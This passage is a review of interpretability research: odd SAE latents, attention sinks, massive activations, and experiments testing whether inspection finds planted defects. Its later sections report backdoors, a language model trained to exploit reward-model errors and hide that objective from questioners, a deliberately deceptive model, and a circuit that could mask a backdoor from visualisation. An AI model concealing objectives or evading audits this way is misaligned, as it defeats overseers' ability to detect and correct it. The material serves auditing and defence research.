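| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Steering changes the topic as predicted in over 75% of cases |
| Null-space | Directions that barely affect any token's score | Over 20% of the reading weights lie in those directions |
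| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share that letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUROC above 0.75 |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Some of these latents have an obvious reason to be active so often. For example, a model must always track its position in a sentence, if only to predict the full stop. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are mostly in the first ten layers, while the alphabet latents become dense only in the last layer, just before the model chooses a token.

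The context-binding latents come in pairs. In one text, one latent in a pair fired on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference. The team steered the model with each latent and had a second language model judge which latent's passages the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge found 4% of cases unclear when the passages came from the text being continued, and 71% when they came from other texts. Each latent seems to mark whichever topic is current, so a fixed label for it would be wrong in most texts. The team could not rule out that it stands for some general property too abstract to name.

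Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and most of their interpretations come from one small model. They suspect that some of the unexplained latents are noisy mixtures of ordinary ones. The title's claim that dense latents are features is well supported for the groups they tested by intervention, but much less so for the rest.

### Neurons and latents that adjust confidence

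In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found a use for some neurons that look like wasted capacity because they have large weights but favour no particular token. These are called entropy neurons, after the measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Low entropy means the model is confident.

Entropy neurons work through normalisation. Before a model scores the possible next tokens, it divides the residual stream h by its length |h|:

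normalised h = √n × h / |h|

Here n is the number of entries in h. Some directions in the stream, together called the null space, have almost no effect on any token's score. Writing a large value there lengthens h, so the division shrinks everything else. Suppose two tokens would get scores of 4 and 2, or probabilities of 88% and 12%. If activity in the null space doubles the length of h, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The same token is still the most likely, but the model's confidence in it is lower.

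Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found latents that do the same job. About 0.4% of the latents in the last layer read strongly from the null space, but they made up 40% of the dense ones. Their activations followed no recognisable pattern in the text, so exemplars gave no basis for naming them. Removing the direction of one of these latents lowered the model's entropy, with a much larger change than for 50 randomly chosen latents. When the team repeated the ablation with the normalisation held at its original value, the effect shrank substantially, as it should if the latent works by lengthening h.

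Other null-space latents had hardly any effect on entropy. The team suggests that some of them may carry the signal for attention sinks, which also seemed odd but turned out to have a use.

### A sum hidden in a citation

Sometimes a unit is responding to what its label describes, but the observer hasn't noticed it in the input. Researchers traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One of the units fires when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it pushes the model towards an answer ending in 5. It also fired in tables of astronomical measurements and lists of scientific references, where no sum was written out.

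The examples contained implicit sums. One reference gave the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, and the model had to predict the year next. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. In an astronomical table, a measurement had begun at minute 6, and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that this one would end at minute 45, which is 6 + 39.

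To test this reading, the researchers replaced the unit's activity with that of a similar unit for adding 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence, because 9 + 9 ends in 8 and a general disturbance would not be expected to produce that particular year. It doesn't prove that every puzzling activation of the unit has such an explanation, since the researchers found a reason to expect a 5 in many of the examples they inspected, but not necessarily in all.

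The same model correctly completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, although its units for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9. The 9 is an intermediate result, which the same units pass on to the multiplication. An engineer who saw only the push towards 9 might take it for the beginning of a mistake.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

Each attention head in a transformer decides how much to read from the current token and from each earlier one. It calculates a score s for every token and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

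weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …]

In most language models, many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token of the text, whatever it is. This pattern, called an attention sink, looks like a fault because the first token is often only a start marker with no content, so the head seems to be taking no information from the text.

Most researchers favour the explanation that the weights must add up to 1, so a head has no direct way of ignoring every token. Suppose a head scores the first token 5 and ten other tokens 0. The first token gets exp(5) / (exp(5) + 10), or about 94% of the weight. If the head reads almost nothing from that token, its output will be close to zero, and the head is in effect switched off. Without the first token, the other ten would get 10% each, and the head would add an average of their contents to the residual stream. *Retrofitting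 Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes this as useless noise that makes the model's predictions less accurate.

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) cites two heads that are active on some inputs and dormant on others. One, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Llama 2 7B, is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Ran-Milo also reports that a model's performance collapsed on long texts when Xiao and colleagues, who named attention sinks, deleted the sink tokens from its memory.

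Sink tokens usually also have massive activations: a few of the numbers in their residual stream are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal. These numbers stay nearly the same whatever the text says. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add the huge values, which stay in the residual stream through the middle of the network until one or a few late layers cancel them with values of the opposite sign. In each of seven models, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary had massive activations when placed first in the text, so the cause is mainly position. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the trigger to a single number in the input of one MLP layer.

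Normalisation connects the spikes to the sinks. Suppose two tokens have the values (3000, 1, 2) and (3000, −2, 1). Dividing each by its length makes them almost identical, because the 3000 dominates. Every token with a spike therefore gives the attention heads nearly the same input, which provides a stable target that doesn't depend on the text.

Massive activations harm a model's answers only when someone tries to compress the model by running it with low-precision numbers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) calls them the main obstacle to doing this. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values. If those values have to cover the range from −3,800 to 3,800, they are about 30 apart, and an ordinary activation of 1 rounds to zero.

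### How long repetitions imitate a first token

Attention sinks can also cause wrong outputs. Some language models, when asked to repeat one word many times, start correctly and then drift into unrelated text. One of the first Llama models drifted from "poem" to a passage about the Industrial Revolution. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to the neurons that create the sinks.

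The model first has to distinguish the initial token from the others. In Llama 2, the heads of the first attention layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The initial token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself, which gives it a distinctive representation. One or two neurons in an early MLP layer, which Yona and colleagues call sink neurons, then respond to that representation and add the massive activation.

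When a word is repeated many times in a row, an attention head reads mostly copies of the current token, so the result is nearly the same as if the token attended only to itself. Suppose ten other tokens come before the repeated words and the head attends to everything equally. After 20 repetitions, those ten tokens still receive a third of the attention, but after 1,000 they receive only 1%. Yona and colleagues prove that as the repetitions continue, the last token's representation approaches the one it would have if it stood alone. The sink neurons then fire on the repeated words as well, and later layers treat them all as sinks. This took between 450 and 4,000 repetitions in the four models they examined.

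To check the neurons' role, the team set them to zero. In all four models, the massive activations shrank on both the first token and the repeated words, which shows that the neurons produce them in both places. Permanently ablating the neurons would be a poor repair, because it would also remove the normal sink.

The team's repair leaves the first token unchanged. It records the sink neuron's activation on the second token, where no sink should occur, and copies that value to every later token. As with the toy cow detector's grass unit, a typical value is a safer replacement than zero. In the examples Yona and colleagues show, the repaired model keeps repeating the word.

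They also ran three models on five standard tests before and after the repair. The scores changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points, which they call negligible. That seems fair for the two Llama models, whose scores moved in both directions. Mistral 7B, however, got slightly worse on all five tests, by about 0.5 to 1.1 points. This may be because the repair also suppresses sinks at full stops and line breaks, which can form in ordinary text, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe.

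The explanation has gaps. Repeating some words, such as "dust", did not create sinks in Llama 2, and the way its first layer recognises the first token did not carry over to the other models. Yona and colleagues show examples of the repair but report no success rate. Even so, this is one of the clearer cases in which researchers explained a real failure through an odd activation. The neurons involved are sound. They respond to a signal that normally marks the first token, and long repetitions happen to produce the same signal.

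### High-norm patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide a picture into small patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues reported that a few patches in large vision transformers have much larger activations than the rest. Many of these patches lie in plain areas, such as a clear sky, so a map of the model's attention highlights those areas. An observer might reasonably suspect that the model is using the background as a shortcut.

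The team trained simple classifiers on the activations of individual patches and found that high-norm patches held less information than ordinary ones about their own position and pixels, but more about what the whole image showed. The model was apparently using patches whose local details were expendable to store information about the image as a whole.

Darcet and colleagues then retrained the models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the picture. The large activations moved from the patches to the registers, and the attention maps became much cleaner. The stored information was useful, but storing it in the patches had degraded the maps and some methods that find objects from a model's internal activations.

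In models that take both images and text, the source of an odd image patch can lie outside the image encoder. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined ten such models. In seven, a few image tokens received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention given to the image. In the other three, they received at most 12%. This difference depended largely on the language model inside each one, so an engineer who retrained only the image encoder might be working on the wrong component.

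### Do language models need sinks?

If sinks are useful but occasionally harmful, it matters whether a model could work without them. Ran-Milo proved that an ordinary attention layer needs them for one kind of task, in which it must output the average of the tokens so far at a special trigger token and zero at every other token.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the layer spreads some of its attention over ordinary tokens when there is no trigger. Its output must still be zero, so whatever it reads from those tokens must be close to zero. But the layer uses the same weights to read tokens when the trigger appears, and it can't calculate their average if what it reads is close to zero. So until the trigger appears, the layer must put nearly all its attention on the first token, which contains nothing.

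The theorem depends on softmax. If a ReLU computes the attention weights instead, they can all be zero, and the layer needs no sink. Ran-Milo confirmed both results by training small models on sequences of 16 tokens. The softmax models developed strong sinks, and the ReLU models did not develop any.

This task is much simpler than language, and in networks with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears somewhere. Researchers also disagree about what sinks in real models are for. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one view in which a sink is an empty position that idle heads attend to, and another in which it holds information for the model to use later. Ran-Milo's theorem supports the first view but doesn't exclude the second.

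Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained language models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The table shows the results of changing the normalisation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the sink ratio measures how common sinks are.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
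| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which treats each number separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

In all three alternatives, the massive activations shrank to a fraction of their usual size while the sinks remained, and the models predicted text at least as well. Massive activations are therefore only one of the ways a model can produce a sink.

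The team gave each head a gate, a number calculated from the current token that can reduce the head's output to zero. With the gates, both the sinks and the massive activations disappeared, and perplexity hardly changed. This fits Ran-Milo's account, because a gated head can output zero without attending to an empty token.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports an experiment that seems to conflict with these results. It used two small models, with 160 and 290 million weights, that had a separate, protected channel for their answer. If massive activations arose only because the residual stream has too many jobs, this design should have removed them. Instead, they formed inside the protected channel, and pressure to keep that channel sparse made them larger. The results are compatible if a model recreates the spike whenever its design leaves no easier way to do the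 same job. Training also matters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a model with 1.4 billion weights that never developed the usual outliers after its developers trained it on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser.

Massive activations may have other benefits that nobody has yet separated from these. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that as massive activations grow during training, models also become better at withstanding small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. This is a correlation, and both could increase simply because training continues.

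In an ordinary transformer, a missing sink may be more informative than a present one. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a learning rate that was too low reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 18.6% and raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8. They propose the ratio as a rough indicator of whether training is going well, but it isn't reliable, because keeping the learning rate high until the end raised both the ratio, to 56.8%, and perplexity, to 10.7.

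### Oddities that come from the dictionary

An SAE or a similar dictionary can also produce an oddity that isn't in the model. Model diffing is especially prone to this. Researchers study what chat training adds to a language model with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that describes the original model and the chat-tuned one with a single set of latents. Each latent has one activation but two directions, one for each model. If its direction in the original model has almost no length, the latent seems unique to the chat model, and an engineer might suspect that chat training introduced something new and possibly unwanted.

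Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these latents were not unique at all. Part of the problem was the sparsity penalty. In a simplified case with one latent and one input, let c be the latent's true contribution in one of the models and u the contribution that the crosscoder learns for it. Training minimises

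(c − u)² + λu

where λ is the strength of the penalty and u can't be negative. The minimum is at u = c − λ/2, or at zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept that contributes 3.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the original gets learned contributions of 2.5 and 0. The concept exists in both models, but the penalty has erased the weaker copy.

A latent can also look unique when the crosscoder describes the same concept in the original model with a different combination of latents. To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly unique latent could explain the original model's activations. If it explained them well, the concept was not new. They also trained a crosscoder that limits how many latents can be active and doesn't penalise the size of their contributions. This crosscoder largely avoided the false cases, and the latents that remained unique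 to the chat model included several for refusing requests and one for detecting false information. Chat training had therefore added some concepts, but the first list of unique latents did not reliably identify them.

The dense latents show a simpler effect of the same kind. Most of those active on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues scored each latent i by comparing its reading and writing directions with those of every other latent j:

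score = largest value over j of (similarity of reading directions) × (similarity of writing directions)

Two latents with similarities of −0.97 and −0.96 score 0.93. Such pairs probably arise because a latent's activation can't be negative. If the model uses one direction for a quantity that can be positive or negative, the SAE needs one latent for each sign. Someone who studied the two latents separately might wonder why one is always inactive when the other is active, when they represent opposite signs of the same quantity.

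### Checks before calling a unit defective

The easiest check is to look for the same oddity in other models and on ordinary inputs. Massive activations on the first token appear in many models and in almost any text, so they can't explain why one model gives a wrong answer to one question. A common oddity can still be harmful, though. In all four models that Yona and colleagues examined, long repetitions could set off sink neurons.

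If the unit is a latent, the next step is to check it with a different tool, either by training a second dictionary with another kind of sparsity rule or by looking for the latent's direction in the raw activations. Dense latents passed this check because they appeared with two SAE designs and in two models, but many of the latents that seemed unique to chat models did not pass.

An intervention is most convincing when the suspected function predicts a specific result, such as the year 1998 or an effect that disappears when the normalisation is fixed. The usual controls still apply, especially the check for side effects, because a unit that causes a rare failure may be useful on ordinary inputs.

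A unit that is still unexplained after all this may not be benign. More than half of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B remain unexplained, and some of them may turn out to be noise or to reflect a fault in the model.

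## How reliably does inspecting units find known defects?

Nobody knows how many of the unexplained latents in Gemma 2 2B are faulty, because nobody has a list of that model's faults. Most other networks lack such a list too. To measure how often inspection works, experimenters therefore plant a defect, give the network to a person, team or program that doesn't know what the defect is, and count how often the searcher finds it.

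The number of known defects a searcher finds means little unless we also know how often the same searcher reports a defect in a network that has none. The number also needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the success rate of guessing or of a simpler tool.

### False alarms when faults are rare

When few units are faulty, even a test with a low false alarm rate can flag more sound units than faulty ones. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 units, 20 are faulty, and a test flags 90% of the faulty units and 2% of the sound ones. The test therefore flags 18 faulty units and about 200 sound ones.

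| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty units | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound units | about 200 | about 9,780 | 9,980 |

Only 18 of the roughly 218 flagged units are faulty, or about 8%. An engineer who investigated every flag would examine 11 sound units for each faulty one. In a network with no faulty units, the test would still flag about 200.

A second test with the same error rates would flag about 16 of the 18 faulty units and 4 of the 200 sound ones, so about 80% of the units flagged twice would be faulty. This holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. Reading the same exemplars again would repeat the same errors, so ablating the unit on fresh inputs is a better second test.

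Most of the experiments below recorded whether someone judged a whole network correctly, and only some included a network without defects for comparison. None measured these two rates unit by unit.

### Heat maps and a planted background

Some of the most careful experiments tested heat maps, which mark the input pixels that most influenced an answer, rather than units. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a small network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then distinguished skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had clearly learned to rely on the backgrounds.

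The team compared heat maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that covers only the background. On their similarity scale, a perfect match scores 1 and random maps score almost zero. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. The team also used a more lenient comparison, which weights the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background. All 15 methods then scored at least 0.78, and the two that had scored below 0.08 scored highest. The lenient score therefore seems to partly measure whether a method's maps are consistent with each other. The strict scores still show that most of the maps highlighted the background.

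Wrong labels were harder to detect. The team flipped 10% of the training labels and compared heat maps of the same pictures after training with the right label and with the wrong one. The similarity between the maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, too high to tell the two cases apart. Some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced much the same maps after the team replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers.

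The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the network's predictions and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Network | Gradient map | SmoothGrad map | Integrated Gradients map |
|---|---|---|---|
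| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, the sound network and the one with the shortcut got the same median rating. Participants firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

These scores can't be applied directly to units, because a heat map shows where the decisive pixels are, while a unit's exemplars may show what those pixels have in common. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that methods for dissecting a network's internal representations might suit these tasks better. The results for people are more likely to apply to units, because someone who finds a sky neuron in a bird classifier also has to judge whether an unexpected feature is reason to reject the network. Many participants noticed that the map highlighted an unexpected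 part of the picture, but as a group they did not clearly reject the network.

### Shortcuts that the searcher does not suspect

Finding a defect is easier for someone who already suspects the background, but most engineers don't have that hint. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested searches without it in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures switched the answer to that class more than 85% of the time. For a network to count as sound, that figure had to be below 10%.

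Heat maps often indicated a defect in networks that didn't have it. For dogs, the plain gradient map matched the tag's position more closely in a network that ignored the tag (similarity 0.76) than in one that relied on it (0.71). For hand X-rays, four methods scored higher on the faulty network (0.65–0.81) than on the sound one (0.46–0.61), as they should. Inspecting units could mislead in the same way as heat maps, since a network may have a unit that detects printed tags but not use it to choose the class.

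The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. This time a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers told some participants, but not others, about possible shortcuts. The table again shows median ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| What participants saw | Sound network, uninformed | Sound network, informed | Shortcut, uninformed | Shortcut, informed |
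|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No uninformed group rejected the faulty network, and the only informed group that did had TCAV, which is also the method closest to inspecting units. A person gives TCAV examples of a concept, such as pictures with stripes. TCAV then finds the concept's direction in a layer's activations and measures how a small step in that direction would change the score for a class. It didn't reliably detect the blurred background, even when the team tested for blur explicitly.

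With an SAE, nobody has to name the concepts first, but the searcher still has to pick out the suspicious latent from thousands of ordinary ones. The study gives no evidence that uninformed people would do this well. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation and argues that some types may detect unknown shortcuts.

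Practitioners did better when they could explore freely. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine learning practitioners a classifier of ten bird species with several planted faults. For example, every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and every pine grosbeak pictured was a red male, although the females are yellow. The practitioners had heat maps, lists of the concepts the classifier used for each species, and a table of its mistakes.

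Two thirds of the participants identified bugs, and the average score was 3.5. A bug earned a full point only if the participant also proposed a suitable correction. The average may overstate how well the tool works, because the researchers steered participants towards four specific failures late in each session and left three experienced participants who had found fewer than two bugs out of the plotted results. All 18 participants used the tool, so the study doesn't measure how many bugs they would have found without it.

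The practitioners were weakest at noticing when a correct answer rested on a bad cue, such as water for hooded mergansers, which is the kind of fault unit inspection is supposed to reveal. They concentrated on visible mistakes and generally didn't consider this possibility until the researchers prompted them. One participant decided from a few pictures that the classifier relied too much on colour, found more pictures that seemed to confirm this, and stopped looking for anything else.

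### Comparing a suspect network with sound ones

A program might detect odd pictures that people overlook. Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *Auditing Visualizations* with 24 altered versions of ResNet-50 and 12 ordinary ones. They used four heat map methods as well as caricatures, which are feature visualisations of a whole layer. To make a caricature, they took a photograph's activations in that layer and searched for a new picture that excites the same combination of neurons as strongly as possible.

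For each method, they measured how far the suspect network's pictures differed from those of the ordinary networks:

anomaly score = (average distance from the suspect's picture to the ordinary networks' pictures) / (average distance between the ordinary networks' pictures)

If the ordinary networks' pictures are 0.20 apart on average and the suspect network's picture is 0.30 away from them, the score is 1.5. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 test photographs and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than each of the 12 ordinary networks' averages, so a thirteenth ordinary network would have roughly a 1 in 13 chance of being wrongly counted as detected.

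Caricatures detected every network with a drastic change, such as training on very noisy pictures. Most of these networks were also noticeably less accurate, so an ordinary test would have revealed a problem. The results were much more mixed for changes that barely affect accuracy:

| Planted change | Networks | Detected by caricatures | Detected by Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 6 | 6 | 1 |
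| Class number printed on some or all training pictures | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The missing classes were nearly impossible to detect from 50 random photographs, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and there was only about a 5% chance that any of the photographs belonged to the missing one. A second test measured whether the pictures could single out the inputs on which a network misbehaves. For the missing classes, caricatures had AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.67, depending on the layer and class. Guessing would give 0.5.

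The second test also limits what the six successes with backdoors show. In five of the seven layers, caricatures separated pictures with the trigger from other pictures with AUROCs of only 0.37 to 0.71. The last layer tested did better, at 0.69 to 0.93, and the heat maps reached at least 0.94. An engineer can therefore see from a caricature that a network is unusual without learning what is wrong with it, and the cause might be a harmless difference in training.

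### Recognising the trigger of a backdoor

A more demanding test is to have people name the defect. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in one ResNet-50. Four used a small patch as the trigger, such as a smiley that made the network output "bullfrog". Four used the style of the whole picture, such as a jaguar's coat. The other four used an ordinary object, such as a fork, which made the network output "cicada".

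The team first gave 16 heat map methods pictures that already contained a trigger patch. Most located the patch little or no better than a simple edge detector did. The team then tested nine tools that don't need an example of the trigger. These tools generate or assemble pictures likely to produce the target answer. Groups of 100 people looked at ten pictures per backdoor and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

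With the best single tool, people picked the right trigger 49% of the time. If those who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of all answers came from recognising it. No tool worked for the style backdoors.

To test units directly, Casper and colleagues passed ordinary pictures through the network, doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer in turn, and picked the ten neurons that most increased the score for the target class. Feature visualisations of these neurons helped people less than visualisations of the class output itself. They suggest that several neurons together usually detect a trigger, and that many of the ten visualisations showed things unrelated to it.

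The selection method may also explain the result. Doubling an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so the method would never select a neuron that responds only to smileys if the ordinary pictures contain no smileys. Artificial Brain Stimulation avoids this problem by setting each neuron to a series of levels. The result is therefore good evidence against this way of choosing neurons, but weaker evidence against inspecting neurons in general.

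*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that followed. One entry beat the 49% record. Five entries also included guesses at four further backdoor triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two entries had all four right, two had three, and one had only the spoon. There was no list of options to choose from, so 15 right answers out of 20 is impressive.

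TextCAVs, one of the two perfect entries, used CLIP to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, then calculated how much a step in that direction would raise the target class's score. It did the same for a clean network and listed the words whose effects differed most between the two networks. This comparison removes concepts that a clean network would also associate with the class, but it requires a clean network, which an engineer may not have.

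The searchers in both studies knew that the network had backdoors and which class each one targeted. In practice, an engineer might have to check 1,000 classes without knowing whether the network has any defects. Casper and colleagues add that planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, so naturally occurring defects may be harder to find. The style backdoors remained unsolved after the competition.

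### A language model with a planted objective

Searches for triggers in language models have been less successful. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) analyses a 2023 competition in which entrants had to reconstruct trigger texts from the outputs those texts produced. The best methods had a recall of about 0.16, roughly what random sentences similar to the known triggers would achieve. Entrants also found texts that produced the target outputs by accident, and had trouble telling them from the planted triggers. The competition tested searching for inputs rather than inspecting units, but anyone who starts from a suspicious unit could run into the same false alarms.

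*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, came closer to a real inspection. The team planted a general tendency rather than a single trigger. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores replies in place of human judges. The team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on synthetic documents describing all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

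The model also began to exploit the other five, and new errors it read about in a prompt. The team concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective when questioned.

Four teams of researchers who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three could examine both the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. The fourth team lacked both kinds of access, so we can't tell which kind mattered. With only four teams, the result could also be luck. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, it would be the fourth team one time in four.

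All three teams that succeeded did so by finding the small set of training documents that described the errors. Some used SAE latents that were highly active on those documents, and others used careful prompting to get the model to reveal information. The fastest team used an SAE, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search could have replicated its solution by converting the documents to embeddings and looking for those close in meaning to a query. For this team, the SAE was a convenient search tool but added no information beyond what was in the text.

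In a follow-up, the researchers studied eight auditing techniques and found other ways of using SAEs that did outperform the embedding search. They already knew the answer by then, so this doesn't show that a team that didn't know it would have chosen the right technique. The task may also have been unrealistically easy, because the training data stated the errors in plain words, which is probably not true of most real defects.

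Another small study used a publicly released model that Anthropic had trained to deceive. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compared answers where the model hid something with answers where it confessed, and found 43 latents whose activity differed reliably. The difference disappeared when the analysis covered whole conversations instead of the model's answers alone. Some of the latents reflected language patterns that predated the deceptive training, so they might also fire on honest text. The study started with answers already sorted into the two kinds, which an engineer looking for unknown deception would not have.

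Repeating such experiments with people is difficult. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for firm statistics is nearly impossible. The paper introduces AI agents that carry out audits instead. An agent can start afresh on the same model many times, so its success rate can be measured.

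### Why a convincing unit can mislead

Defects are hard to find this way partly because the examples people inspect can be misleading. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share a simple theme, but the same neuron seemed to have a different theme when the researchers used another collection of sentences. One reason is that each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A label based on encyclopedia articles may therefore not hold for chat messages.

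Feature visualisation doesn't depend on a collection of inputs, but it can mislead too. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that someone can build a circuit into an image classifier that makes a neuron's visualisation show an arbitrary picture, unrelated to the neuron's behaviour on photographs. This works because optimised pictures look very different from photographs, so a network can process the two differently. A dishonest supplier could use such a circuit to hide a backdoor from inspection. The team also found that unmanipulated networks process visualisations very differently from natural pictures, so even their visualisations can be a poor guide to what they do with real inputs.

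People may also inspect the wrong neurons. A neuron that responds to one class is easy to understand, and researchers measure this property with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (average activation on the favourite class − average on other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

A search that begins with the most selective neurons, because they are the easiest to interpret, may miss the ones that matter for the defect. Selectivity measures how much more strongly a neuron responds to one class than to the others. For example, a neuron that averages 0.9 on cows and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that ablating highly selective neurons did no more damage to a network's accuracy than ablating others. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. In a small CIFAR-10 image classifier, the penalty reduced selectivity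 by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy.

### Would another dictionary contain the same latent?

SAE latents add another source of error, because a second SAE trained on the same model may not contain the suspicious latent. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different latents. In their own experiments, they compared SAEs trained on activations from 5 million to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on activations from 500 million.

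The latents of two SAEs were paired one to one to maximize the total similarity of the paired directions. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match when the smaller SAE was trained on 5 million tokens, and 29% when it was trained on 50 million. Even the smallest SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the large one, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a particular latent will appear in another SAE.

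A latent with no match in a second SAE may still be meaningful. Ghosh and colleagues also cite findings that different SAEs cover similar spaces overall. They also cite evidence that the latents which change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small groups of directions that do recur. Two SAEs may therefore divide the same information differently. An engineer could check whether a suspicious direction can be rebuilt from a few latents in the second SAE, even if no single latent matches it.

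A latent can also fire on a text but not on a paraphrase of it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often latents stay active after paraphrasing in SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring latents and set the rest to zero. In their largest SAE for GPT-2, common latents stayed active 95.6% of the time, but rare ones only 58.5%.

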